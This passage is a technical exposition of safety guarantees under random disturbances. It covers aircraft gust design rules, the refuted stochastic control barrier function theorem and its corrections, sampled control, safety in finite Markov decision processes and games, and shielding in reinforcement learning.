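The structure has a margin for stronger disturbances because it normally has to withstand 1.5 times the calculated *limit load*, which is the largest load the designer expects in service. This margin serves the same purpose as the space between $5W$ and walls at $7W$.

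The second model treats the turbulence as Gaussian, so it has no largest gust. The 1999 draft sets the design intensity of this turbulence at 90 feet per second at sea level, falling to 79 at 24,000 feet and above. For aircraft that respond non-linearly, the draft takes 40% of this figure as the standard deviation, which makes the design intensity 2.5 standard deviations. The draft gets a finite load by choosing this cutoff, but the cutoff does not bound the gusts in the model, because a Gaussian variable is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its mean about 1.2% of the time.

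Both sets of figures are based on flight records. FAA's *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994) traces the measurements back to 1933. From 1946, recorders on many types of airliner logged speed, height and load factor, the force on the aircraft relative to its weight. Analysts can use such records to calculate the gust that would have caused a jolt. The later figures draw on a British programme that used the digital flight recorders of airliners in normal service. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2014), the FAA adopted the working group's recommendations in the form European regulators had already adopted, with some changes.

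The FAA kept two models because individual gusts might not follow the statistics of continuous turbulence, and because a review found no single method that handled both satisfactorily. Its guidance also has designers correct the Gaussian model when a vertical and a sideways gust strike together. They reduce both gusts as Gaussian statistics would suggest, then multiply by a further 0.85, a factor that comes from severe gusts measured by a research aircraft. This extra reduction makes sense if the tails are heavier than Gaussian, because two strong gusts at once are then rarer relative to a single very strong one.

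This combined case was added to the rule after an aircraft lost an engine housing from its wing. Accident investigators then asked the FAA to consider loads from several directions at once, according to the agency's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2013). Even when the limit on each component of a disturbance is correct, the limits may leave out a dangerous combination of components.

One member of the working group objected to $F_g$. He accepted the gust met once in 70,000 hours as a design level, but thought the chance of meeting the design gust should be the same at every moment of flight. An $F_g$ below one lowers the design gust at low altitude, so an aircraft flying there is more likely to meet a gust stronger than the design gust. The majority answered that airliners spend only part of their time at each altitude, and that the factor merely accounts for this. Neither side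 proposed designing for the strongest possible gust.

### What a record of past gusts can prove

The simplest way to estimate a bound is to record $n$ gusts and take the largest. If the gusts are independent and come from the same distribution, then with 95% confidence the chance $\delta$ that a new gust exceeds this maximum is below about $3/n$. The resulting guarantee involves both the risk of failure in flight and the risk that the recorded sample was misleading. Mestres and colleagues derive guarantees of this kind from recorded disturbances, without needing a hard bound.

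Twenty-eight hours of records at 100 gusts a second give about ten million samples, so $\delta$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The chance that a gust exceeds the bound in the next hour could still be 10%. The designer needs about 3,000 hours of records to bring that down to 0.1%. No finite record is enough for a flight of unlimited length, because it can't show that $\delta$ is zero.

How quickly the data approach a true bound depends on the shape of the distribution. If gusts are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, one in a hundred falls within 1% of the limit, so a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it well. If gusts follow a Gaussian cut off at $6\sigma$, one within $0.1\sigma$ of the limit occurs about once in 600 million steps, or 70 days of continuous recording. In any shorter record, cuts at $6\sigma$ and $10\sigma$ look practically the same, although the $10\sigma$ cut makes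 the guaranteed set two-thirds wider.

Designers often add a margin, for instance by doubling the largest recorded value. If the disturbances are Gaussian, raising the bound from $5\sigma$ to $10\sigma$ divides the risk per step by about $4 \times 10^{16}$. With the cubic tail described earlier, it divides the risk by only eight. Distinguishing these cases requires data on rare extreme gusts, which the record mostly lacks.

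Real gusts are not independent either. They come in storms, and a hundred readings in one second may all describe the same gust, so ten million readings can hold far less information than the ten million independent readings the formula requires. A record from calm weeks may contain no storms.

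## Random motion near a boundary, and a safety theorem that had to be corrected

Every drone so far has moved in steps, with one gust per step. Many models in engineering and finance instead use continuous time, with random pushes acting at every moment. Safety with probability one then depends on what happens in arbitrarily short times near the edge of the safe set. This is easy to get wrong. In 2021, *Automatica*, a leading control journal, published a false theorem about safety in this setting, and other researchers relied on it.

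### Brownian motion

If a second is divided into $n$ steps and the drone gets an independent Gaussian push with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each, the variances add up, so its total displacement after one second has variance $\sigma^2$ for any $n$. As $n$ grows, the motion approaches a limit called *Brownian motion*. Standard Brownian motion, written $W_t$, starts at zero and follows a continuous path. Its change over any period of length $t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $t$, and is independent of the past.

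A *stochastic differential equation* adds a steady push to this noise:

$$dX_t = \mu(X_t)\,dt + \sigma(X_t)\,dW_t.$$

Over a short time $\Delta$, the state changes by about $\mu\Delta$ plus a Gaussian term with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$. The first term is the *drift*, which includes the control, and the second is the *diffusion*.

For small $\Delta$, $\sqrt{\Delta}$ is much larger than $\Delta$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both one, the drift contributes 0.01 in a hundredth of a second and the noise about 0.1. In a millionth of a second, the noise is a thousand times larger than the drift. A system very close to a wall can hit it in a very short time, so noise there overwhelms any fixed drift.

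A safety proof usually follows some function $h$ of the state. In one dimension its expected rate of change is

$$\mathcal{L}h = \mu h' + \tfrac12\sigma^2 h''.$$

The second term, which ordinary calculus lacks, comes from the noise and the curvature of $h$. For example, Brownian motion $W_t$ has no drift, but $W_t^2$ grows on average by one per unit of time because $W_t$ has variance $t$.

### A condition that holds only on average

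A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Without noise, a policy keeps the system safe if it always picks a control for which $dh/dt \ge -h$. Then $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-t}$, so it never reaches zero. The method is popular because a computer can check the condition from the current state alone, and can often find a suitable control by solving a small optimisation problem.

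Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the method to Brownian noise. He recognised that the old condition might be inadequate there and replaced $dh/dt$ by the expected rate of change, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}h(x) \ge -h(x) \quad\text{whenever } h(x) > 0.$$

He called such an $h$ a *zero control barrier function*. He stated as a theorem that a system stays in the safe set forever with probability one if it starts there and always satisfies this condition. The journal version appeared in 2021.

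In December 2023, So and colleagues refuted the theorem using Brownian motion with no control. Let the safe set be $x \ge 0$ and take $h(x) = x$. Brownian motion has no drift and $h$ has no curvature, so $\mathcal{L}h = 0$, which is at least $-x$ for every positive $x$. The theorem would then imply that Brownian motion never becomes negative. But if it starts at zero, it is as likely to be negative as positive at every later time.

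Starting farther inside does not help for long. Suppose the path starts at $x = 1$. Once it has touched zero, it is equally likely to be on either side at time $t$, so the chance of having touched zero by then is twice the chance of being below zero:

$$P(\text{touching zero by time } t) = 2\Phi(-1/\sqrt{t}).$$

This is 32% by time 1 and 92% by time 100, and it approaches one.

A policy can even satisfy Clark's condition while steering towards the wall. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives an example with constant noise and a drift towards the wall equal to the system's distance from it. The drift alone would bring the system ever closer to the wall without reaching it, but with noise, a system that starts at the wall has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side at any given later time.

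Clark's condition does give a weaker guarantee. Suppose $\mathcal{L}h \ge -kh$ and $h$ is never larger than $c$ in the safe set. Until the system leaves, $e^{kt}h$ does not fall on average, and it follows that

$$P(\text{safe until time } T) \ge \frac{h(x_0)}{c}\,e^{-kT}.$$

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound of this form, but with $c$ instead of $k$ in the exponent. This must be a slip, because multiplying $h$ by a small constant would then improve the bound arbitrarily. The correct bound falls to zero as $T$ grows, so it gives no guarantee over unlimited time.

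So and colleagues name five papers that had used the false guarantee. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists both Clark's paper and the refutation in its references.

### An induction that never gets past one instant

Clark picks a small level $\theta$ and divides time into stretches when $h$ is below $\theta$ and stretches when it is above. Below $\theta$, the condition implies that $h$ falls on average by at most $\theta$ per unit of time. Clark constructs a comparison process that falls at exactly this rate during those stretches, with the same noise as $h$, and stays constant during the others. If $h$ is at least as high as the comparison process at the start of a stretch, it is still at least as high at the end. He then applies this argument to each stretch in turn.

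Each step is correct, but together the stretches have to cover all of time, and for Brownian motion they do not. To show this, So and colleagues consider the moment the path reaches $\theta$. At any later time, however soon, the path is below $\theta$ with probability one half. The chance that it dips below $\theta$ immediately is therefore at least one half. By Blumenthal's zero–one law, an event that depends only on the immediate future of a Brownian path has probability zero or one, so this chance must be one. By symmetry, the path also rises above $\theta$ immediately. All the later crossings in Clark's list therefore happen at the same instant, so the induction covers infinitely many stretches of zero length and no later time.

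The proof leaves out the effect of these crossings. Tanaka's formula shows that *local time*, a measure of how much a path lingers at a level, lowers $h$ relative to the comparison process. For a standard Brownian path that starts at $\theta$, the average loss by time $t$ is $\sqrt{t/2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sqrt t$. Clark's proof allows for a fall of only $\theta t$, which is much less when $t$ is small.

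### How hard the control has to push

Clark's paper also has a theorem about a second kind of barrier, and that theorem still holds. A *reciprocal* barrier $B$, such as $1/h$, grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, so the system is safe as long as $B$ stays finite. Clark's proof used the same induction, which So and colleagues could not repair. They could not find a counterexample to the theorem either, and proved it another way, by including the local time and bounding it with high probability.

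Nishimura and Hoshino have a condition that allows a shorter proof. They require

$$\mathcal{L}B \le \lambda B$$

for some constant $\lambda > 0$, with a $B$ that also grows to infinity if the state runs off to infinity. Then $e^{-\lambda t}B$ is a supermartingale, and a standard inequality gives

$$P(B \text{ reaches } K \text{ by time } t) \le \frac{e^{\lambda t}B(x_0)}{K}.$$

To reach infinity, $B$ would have to pass every level $K$, so the probability that it reaches infinity by time $t$ is zero. This is true for every finite $t$, so the system stays safe forever with probability one.

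If $h$ is the distance to a flat wall and $B = 1/h$ near it, the condition becomes

$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - \lambda h.$$

So and colleagues derive a corrected zero-barrier condition with the same leading term, $\sigma^2/h$. The drift away from the wall must grow without limit as the drone approaches, whereas Clark's false condition allows it to be zero or even negative.

A test due to the mathematician William Feller gives the exact threshold. Let $h$ have drift $\mu$ and diffusion $\sigma$, and define the *scale function* $s$ by

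$$s'(x) = \exp\left(-2\int_1^x \frac{\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)^2}\,dz\right).$$

The chance of reaching a low level $a$ before a high level $b$, starting from $x$ between them, is

$$\frac{s(b)-s(x)}{s(b)-s(a)}.$$

If $s(a)$ falls to minus infinity as $a$ approaches zero, this chance goes to zero and $h$ never reaches zero. When $\mu/\sigma^2$ equals $\gamma/h$, the formula gives $s'(x) = x^{-2\gamma}$, whose integral down to zero is infinite exactly when $\gamma$ is at least $\tfrac12$.

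Brownian motion gives a geometric picture of this threshold. A Brownian particle's distance from a fixed point has $\gamma = \tfrac12$ if the particle moves in a plane and $\gamma = 1$ if it moves in three-dimensional space. In both cases, if the particle starts away from the point, the distance never reaches zero. A process with constant noise and any $\gamma$ below $\tfrac12$ is certain to reach zero.

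The reciprocal barrier thus requires $\gamma = 1$ near the wall, which is twice the necessary push. Replacing $1/h$ with $-\ln h$ near the wall in the same proof removes the excess.

A push that becomes infinite at the wall may still not keep the system from hitting it if the push grows too slowly. In an example from So and colleagues, the noise is constant and the drift is $h^{-1/2}$, which grows more slowly than $1/h$ near the wall. With $\sigma = 1$, the scale function gives the probability of ever hitting the wall from a distance $x$ as $(1+4\sqrt{x})\,e^{-4\sqrt x}$. This is 9% at a distance of 1 and 41% at 0.25.

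Their paper contains a smaller error of its own, in its lemma on the growth rate. For drifts with $\mu/\sigma^2 = \gamma h^{-p}$, where either $p = 1$ and $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$, or $p > 1$, the lemma states that $h$ never reaches zero and that its lowest value over all time is positive. The first claim is correct, but the second conflicts with the paper's appendix when $p = 1$ and $\gamma = \tfrac12$, or $p > 1$. In those cases the scale function is infinite at both ends, and the appendix shows that $h$ comes arbitrarily close to zero. Similarly, a particle in Brownian motion in a plane never hits a given point but enters every circle around it, however small.

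This affects how much control the policy needs, but not safety. With $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and a drift of $1/(2h)$, the drone will eventually need more control than any fixed limit allows. With $\gamma = 1$ and a start at distance 1 from a single wall, the chance of ever coming within $a$ of the wall is $a$. The drift therefore has a 1% chance of ever having to exceed 100 and a 0.1% chance of ever having to exceed 1,000. These probabilities fall so slowly that the average peak drift is infinite.

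### Which sets can a diffusion never leave?

Mathematicians studied this problem long before control barrier functions, as part of *stochastic viability* theory. Doss linked stochastic equations to ordinary ones in 1977. Aubin and Da Prato described the directions in which a noisy path can move without leaving a set, using what they called stochastic tangent cones. Bardi and Jensen (2002) used a second-order normal cone, which captures the curvature of the edge as well as its direction. Da Prato and Frankowska (2004) found a form that is easier to compute. At every point $x$ on the edge, with outward direction $u$, it requires

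$$\sigma(x)^{\top}u = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Big\langle u,\; \mu(x) - \tfrac12\sum_j D\sigma^j(x)\,\sigma^j(x)\Big\rangle \le 0,$$

where $\sigma^j$ is the $j$-th column of the matrix $\sigma$ and $D\sigma^j$ contains its derivatives.

The first condition means that noise at the edge acts only along the edge. Any noise across it would carry the state out immediately, just as Brownian motion starting at zero immediately leaves the half-line $x \ge 0$. The second condition means that the drift, after a correction, must not point outwards.

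A round room shows why the drift needs a correction. Suppose a drone is at the wall of a round room with a radius of one metre, and the noise pushes it only sideways, along the wall. A straight sideways step of length $\epsilon$ takes it to a distance of $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$ from the centre, or about $1+\epsilon^2/2$, which is outside the room. Brownian steps over a time $\Delta$ have an average square of $\sigma^2\Delta$, so the noise moves the drone outwards at an average rate of $\sigma^2/2$, and the drift has to point inwards at least that strongly. Around a round pillar, the same effect moves the drone away from the pillar, so the drift may even point weakly towards it.

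Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2018), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, work out both cases for a parabola. If the safe set lies above $y = x^2$ and the noise at the lowest point is horizontal with variance $\alpha$ per unit of time, the drift there must point upwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$. If it lies above $y = -x^2$, with the same noise at the top of the curve, the drift there may point downwards at up to $\alpha$.

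Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues (2018), in *Another proof for the equivalence between invariance of closed sets*, give a short proof of a result that connects safety under Brownian noise to worst-case design. They replace the noise with an adversary that can push with any strength, but only in the directions in which the noise acts, and they use the corrected drift. A closed set is safe with probability one under the noise exactly when no such adversary can force the system out of it. The previous section used the same standard for gusts, but with a bound on their strength.

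The proof that rules out noise across the boundary assumes bounded drift. A reciprocal barrier works despite such noise only because its drift is infinite at the boundary. A probability-one guarantee under Brownian noise therefore requires either noise whose component across the boundary vanishes there or a control that grows without limit near the boundary.

### Staying above zero and never touching it

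A standard example of noise that fades at the edge is the *square-root process*, which is common in financial models:

$$dX_t = \kappa(\theta - X_t)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{X_t}\,dW_t.$$

The drift pulls $X$ towards a level $\theta$ at a rate $\kappa$, and the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{x}$, vanishes at zero. The square root has an infinite slope there, so Da Prato and Frankowska's theorem does not apply. Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand avoid this problem by rewriting the correction in terms of the squared noise, $\sigma^2x$, which is smooth. They also remove the part of the correction that belongs to directions without noise. No correction remains at zero, so $X$ stays in the closed set $x \ge 0$ exactly when the drift there, $\kappa\theta$, is not negative.

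Without that removal, the condition would be $\kappa\theta \ge \sigma^2/2$, which is too strict for staying at or above zero. It is, however, the well-known condition for never touching zero, usually written

$$2\kappa\theta \ge \sigma^2.$$

Feller's test confirms this. Near zero the ratio of drift to squared diffusion is about $\kappa\theta/(\sigma^2x)$, so $\gamma = \kappa\theta/\sigma^2$, which has to be at least $\tfrac12$.

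When $\kappa = \theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, a process that starts above zero never touches it. If $\sigma = 2$ instead, the process touches zero repeatedly but never goes below it. If $X$ is a drone's distance from a wall and touching the wall counts as a crash, the drone is safe with probability one when $\sigma = 1$ and certain to crash when $\sigma = 2$. If only going through the wall counts, it is safe for both values. The drift near the wall is about one in both cases, so safety with probability one doesn't need unlimited control.

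The same mechanism can keep a process between two boundaries. Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand also study noise proportional to $\sqrt{X(1-X)}$, which vanishes at both 0 and 1. If the noise has strength $\eta$ and the drift is again $\kappa(\theta - X)$, the process never touches 0 when $\kappa\theta \ge \eta^2/2$. By symmetry, it never touches 1 when $\kappa(1-\theta) \ge \eta^2/2$.

Researchers have since extended the theory to systems with memory, in which past pushes continue to act with changing weights. *Weak Solutions of Stochastic Volterra Equations in Convex Domains with General Kernels* (Abi Jaber, Alfonsi and Szulda, 2025) shows that such a system has a solution that stays in a closed convex set if the corresponding systems without memory can stay there and the weights meet a further condition. Roughly, the condition is that if a weighted sum of pushes is non-negative at the moment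 of each push, it is non-negative at all other times too.

A designer can rarely choose how the noise behaves near the boundary. It may fade as a price or a population approaches zero, but wind does not weaken when a drone nears the limit of its permitted airspace. If the noise does not fade, keeping the system safe with probability one requires unlimited control.

### What a limited control can do

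Suppose the drone is again in the corridor with a wall one metre away on each side. The policy chooses the drone's velocity directly, and the wind is Brownian with $\sigma = 0.5$, so the displacement from wind alone over one second has a standard deviation of half a metre. If the drone's top speed is $U$ metres per second, the block argument again shows that a collision is certain, because in any second the wind has a fixed positive chance of pushing the drone more than $2+U$ metres in one direction.

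The best policy is to fly towards the middle at full speed all the time. With a half-width $W$ of one metre, its mean time to a collision from the middle is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2U^2}\left(e^{2UW/\sigma^2}-1\right)-\frac{W}{U}.$$

| Top speed | Mean time to a collision |
|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 6 minutes |
| 2 metres per second | 3 days |
| 3 metres per second | 12 years |
| 4 metres per second | 20,000 years |

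No finite speed guarantees safety with probability one, but a few metres per second is enough for any practical flight if the wind model is right.

A limited control can do better when there is a single wall in an open field, as it could when the drone moved in steps. Nishimura and Hoshino prove the same exponential bound in continuous time, where $U$ is the speed of retreat. If $U = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and the drone starts one metre from the wall, the chance that it ever touches the wall is at most 0.03%.

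### What sampling does to the guarantee

Digital controllers are also limited because they hold each command until the next one. Between commands, the drone moves like the one-line system with Gaussian noise, and that system is certain to leave a corridor even with unlimited control.

How soon it leaves depends on the policy. Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025), in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, derive a policy from the uncontrolled noise. They ask how the state would move if it happened never to leave the safe set, and use the control to reproduce that motion. For the corridor, with $x$ measured from the middle, their method gives the drift

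$$-\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{2W}\tan\left(\frac{\pi x}{2W}\right),$$

which is close to $\sigma^2$ divided by the distance to the nearer wall when that distance is small. In continuous time, the drone is therefore safe for ever with probability one. Wang, Teter and colleagues write that their method characterises all controllers that achieve this. That is too strong, since by Feller's test a drift half or twice as large works too.

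Suppose a computer applies this policy 100 times a second, with $\sigma = 0.5$ as before. Five centimetres from a wall, the policy commands about 5 metres per second away from it, but the wind still has a 9% chance of pushing the drone into the wall before the next command. One millimetre from the wall, the command is 250 metres per second, which would carry the drone 2.5 metres before the next command and through the opposite wall. A rough calculation suggests that this drone would crash within minutes.

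A policy that aims for the middle at every command does far better at the same sampling rate. The drone has 20 standard deviations of room on each side and would stay between the walls for many times the age of the universe, although it has to fly at several metres per second almost constantly. In continuous time, the barrier policy has a stronger guarantee than any policy with a speed limit, but it lets the drone drift close to the walls, where safety depends on an immediate response.

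Wang, Meng and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated cruise control. A 1,650-kilogram car starts 150 metres behind a slower one and is meant to reach 22 metres per second without coming too close. According to the theorem, a reciprocal barrier with no limit on braking keeps the car safe with probability one, but only 90% of the simulated runs were safe. When braking was limited to half the acceleration of gravity, the share of safe runs fell to 25%. With a milder barrier, which requires only that $h$ does not fall on average, 70% of runs were safe without the limit and 65% with it.

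Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the gap between 90% and 70% could be chance, but the fall from 90% to 25% is too large for that. In the plotted run, the reciprocal barrier required a peak force of about 2.6 times the car's weight, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. Without a limit, 10% of runs were unsafe, which Wang, Meng and colleagues attribute to numerical error. But a real car could fail in the same way, because a computer that updated the brakes 2,000 times a second would hold each command for 0.0005 seconds, the same length as the simulation's time step.

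*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) makes a more general criticism of barrier methods. A proof that assumes a suitable control exists at every state already assumes most of its conclusion. If no available control satisfies the condition at some state, the guarantee doesn't apply there. With a reciprocal barrier, limited control and noise that does not fade, this happens close to every wall.

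Some guarantees still hold under sampling, but in a weaker form. In *On stochastic stabilization of sampled systems*, Osinenko and Yaremenko (2021) prove that a policy that stabilises a noisy system in continuous time also gives "practical" stability with held commands, which means it brings the state near its target but not all the way there. Nishimura and Hoshino leave digital inputs for their own barriers to future work and call that task critical for practical use.

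Other work limits the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time, rather than requiring safety with probability one. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this probability to stay below a chosen limit when noise acts in every direction and the safe set has a sufficiently smooth boundary. Most earlier barrier conditions were only sufficient, so a designer who failed to find a barrier could not tell whether the system was unsafe or the search had missed one.

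## A robot with finitely many states: certain safety and merely possible safety

When a system has only finitely many states, a computer can work out exactly from which states lasting safety is certain, and how likely it is from the others. The usual model is a *finite Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.

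Take a warehouse robot that has to reach a charging bay, C, without falling down a flight of stairs, F:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | short | C with probability 0.9, F with probability 0.1 |
| A | long | B |
| B | go | C with probability 0.99, F with probability 0.01 |
| B | back | A |
| C | stay | C |

The safe set consists of A, B and C, and C is an absorbing safe state, like the landed drone.

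### Deleting whatever might fail

To find the states where lasting safety is certain, the computer starts with the whole safe set and works in rounds. In each round it deletes every action that might lead out of the remaining set, however small the chance, and then every state that has no action left. It stops when a round deletes no state. This is the backward recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes, with random disturbances replacing those chosen by an adversary. With finitely many states it always stops, so the fuel problem that Bertsekas found cannot arise. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, note that with a suitable data structure the running time is proportional to the size of the model.

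For the robot, the first round deletes "short" and "go". All three states remain, because A still has "long", B has "back" and C has "stay". But from A or B, the robot is certain to stay safe only if it keeps moving between those two states forever. To reach C it has to risk "short" or "go", and since each of these ends in C or F, it gets only one attempt. Its chance of reaching C is therefore at most 0.99. A real robot would eventually run out of power while moving between A and B. If the model included the battery and counted an empty one as a failure, A and B would be deleted.

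Now suppose "back" drops the robot down the stairs one time in a thousand. The first round deletes "short", "go" and "back", which leaves B with no action, so B is deleted too. In the second round, "long" leads to a deleted state, so A is also deleted and only C is left.

From B, the robot can still choose "go" and stay safe for ever with probability 0.99. Using "back" first only adds risk, because the robot then has to return to B and choose "go" anyway, or take the greater risk of "short". The highest probability of staying safe for ever is therefore 0.99 from both A and B.

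From B, shuttling is safer than "go" for any horizon up to 20 steps, because ten uses of "back" all succeed with probability 0.99004. For longer horizons, "go" is safer.

As long as "back" can fail, the robot's best chance of staying safe for ever is 0.99, no matter how often it fails. If "back" failed once in a billion times, the robot could shuttle for years with little risk, but its best chance of staying safe for ever would still be 0.99. If "back" never failed, that chance would be one.

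### Why lasting safety ends in the certain region

Let $W$ be the set of states that survive the deletions, $n$ the number of states and $\eta$ the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From any state in $W$, a policy that uses only surviving actions is surely safe, since no outcome of these actions leads out of $W$.

From any state outside $W$, every action has probability at least $\eta$ of leading either to failure or to a state that the computer deleted in an earlier round. The same is true from that state, and there are at most $n$ rounds, so under any policy the system fails within $n$ steps with probability at least $\eta^n$. Therefore no policy is almost surely safe outside $W$, which proves the earlier claim that sure and almost-sure safety coincide in these models.

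A state is *limit-sure* if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some policy succeeds from it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even if no single policy succeeds with probability one. No state outside $W$ is limit-sure, because the chance of lasting safety from there is at most $1-\eta^n$. Such a state is at best *positive*, meaning that some policy succeeds with probability above zero. With the faulty "back", A and B are positive and C is sure.

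The block argument from the Gaussian corridor gives a second result. The chance of spending $jn$ steps outside $W$ without failing is at most $(1-\eta^n)^j$, which shrinks to zero as $j$ grows. With probability one, the system therefore either fails or reaches $W$, where the policy can keep it safe. Hence

$$\max P(\text{safe for ever}) = \max P(\text{reaching } W \text{ without failing}).$$

Computing the right-hand side is a standard problem that linear programming solves. For the robot with the faulty "back", $W$ contains only C, and both sides equal 0.99.

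### Staying safe and arriving

Asking for the robot's best chance of lasting safety, or for its best chance of reaching C, leads to the same equations. If "back" is reliable, these are

$$V(A) = \max\{0.9,\ V(B)\}, \qquad V(B) = \max\{0.99,\ V(A)\}.$$

The equations hold whenever $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ are equal and lie anywhere from 0.99 to 1. The largest solution, 1, is the best chance of lasting safety, and the smallest, 0.99, is the best chance of reaching C. With the faulty "back", the second equation becomes $V(B) = \max\{0.99,\ 0.999\,V(A)\}$, and the only solution is 0.99.

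Unlike safety, reaching a target, which computer scientists call *reachability*, can be almost sure without being sure even in a finite process. Suppose a failed "go" leaves the robot at B instead of dropping it. By repeating "go", the robot reaches C with probability one, after 1.01 tries on average, but no fixed number of tries guarantees that it arrives. The argument about crashes does not apply here because never arriving requires infinitely many unlucky outcomes.

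### Opponents

Other people may also affect the robot, for instance by opening and closing doors. In a *turn-based* game, the policy chooses the move in some states and an opponent chooses it in the others. In a *stochastic* game, chance also affects the outcome. The deletion method still works if the computer also deletes every state in which the opponent has a move that might lead out of the remaining states.

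Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger point out in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that the set of almost surely safe states stays the same if an opponent, rather than chance, picks among the possible next states.

De Alfaro and colleagues use a game called hide-or-run to show what changes when both sides move at once and one of them has to reach a goal. A player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and at the same moment the opponent waits or throws. Running gets the player home if the opponent waits, but loses the game if the opponent throws. If the opponent throws while the player is hiding, the player can then go home safely.

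Suppose the player runs with probability $p$ in every round. If the opponent throws in round $k$, the player loses only by hiding in all the earlier rounds and running in this one, which has probability

$$p(1-p)^{k-1} \le p.$$

If the opponent never throws, the player gets home with probability one. The player therefore wins with probability at least $1-p$, and can make $p$ as small as desired.

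No strategy wins with probability one against every opponent. If the player never runs while the opponent has the snowball, the opponent can wait forever and the player never gets home. If the player has a positive chance of running in some round, the opponent can throw in that round and has a positive chance of hitting the player. Reaching home is therefore limit-sure but not almost sure. Winning with a higher probability also takes longer. To win with probability 99.9%, a player who uses the same $p$ in every round needs 1,000 rounds on average against an opponent who only waits.

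If the player only had to stay dry, hiding for ever would be certain to work, as shuttling was for the robot with a reliable "back". De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in the 1998 conference version of *Concurrent Reachability Games*, state that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety coincide even when both sides move at once. Outside the certain region, the opponent has a dangerous reply to each of the player's moves. An opponent who picks replies at random has a fixed positive chance of choosing the dangerous one each time, so the earlier argument with $\eta^n$ still works with a smaller constant.

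### Not knowing the state

All of this assumes that the policy has access to the present state. Suppose the robot with a reliable "back" cannot distinguish A from B and has only two commands, left and right. Left means "short" at A and "back" at B, and right means "long" at A and "go" at B. If someone switches the robot on at A or B with equal probability, either command might make it fall.

The right command is the better choice, with a risk of 0.5%. If the robot is then neither in C nor at the foot of the stairs, it must be at B. It can shuttle safely from then on, but only if it remembers which command it gave last. Its best chance of lasting safety is therefore 0.995, whereas the chance would be 1 if the robot knew where it was.

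To find where safety is certain, the computer now has to keep track of every set of states the robot might be in. With 100 states there are about $10^{30}$ such sets. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the problem is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Policies may also need an enormous memory. In a family of examples from the same paper, the system enters one of several loops, with no indication of which one. The loops' lengths are different prime numbers, and at the last step of each loop one particular action is fatal. A reset action is safe only at the last step of a loop. The policy therefore has to count until all the loops would be at their last step together, and then reset. With ten loops the model has 131 states, but the policy has to count to about 6.5 billion. At every step before that, the system has a 50% chance of returning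 to the start, so such a long run is extremely unlikely, but it will happen over unlimited time.

Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that lasting safety has a positive probability only if the system can reach a state from which some policy is certain to keep it safe. Their proof, as printed, assumes that a system with $n$ states and no certain safety runs some risk within $n$ steps. This bound is too small when the state is hidden. Without the reset action, the system with ten loops can avoid all risk for at most 6.5 billion steps, far more than its number of states. Replacing the bound with $2^n$ steps repairs the proof.

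The best probability of lasting safety is harder still to compute, and no algorithm can even approximate it for every partially observed system. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an exponential-time method for a class of these systems in which observations keep revealing the exact state from time to time.

### Shields

During reinforcement learning, a robot may try dangerous actions. A *shield* is a program that blocks them during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to install one. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In both cases a computer works out the safe actions in advance by solving a safety game. The shield must block actions whose consequences are many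 steps away, since a car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge.

The guarantee depends on the model used for the shield and not on how the learner works, so the learner can be arbitrarily complicated. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this model to be much coarser than the real environment, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that in its main experiments the shielded learners were the only ones that never broke the safety rule, and that shielding also sped up learning. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from small grid worlds, including one with a slippery path beside lava, and computes the risks once before training.

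If "back" is reliable, a shield that allows only certainly safe actions blocks "short" and "go", so the robot never reaches the charging bay. With the faulty "back", no action at A or B is certainly safe. Designers then have to accept some probability of failure, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to enforce a limit on that probability.

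A common type of shield allows any action whose risk is not much greater than the smallest available, where the risk is calculated as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. At B, "go" has a risk of 1%, and "back" followed by the safest route has a risk of 1.099%. A shield that allows risks up to 1.1 times the smallest therefore always allows "back". A learner that always chooses "back" shuttles until it falls, which happens with probability one. Heck and colleagues confirm that shields of this type guarantee no safety at all.

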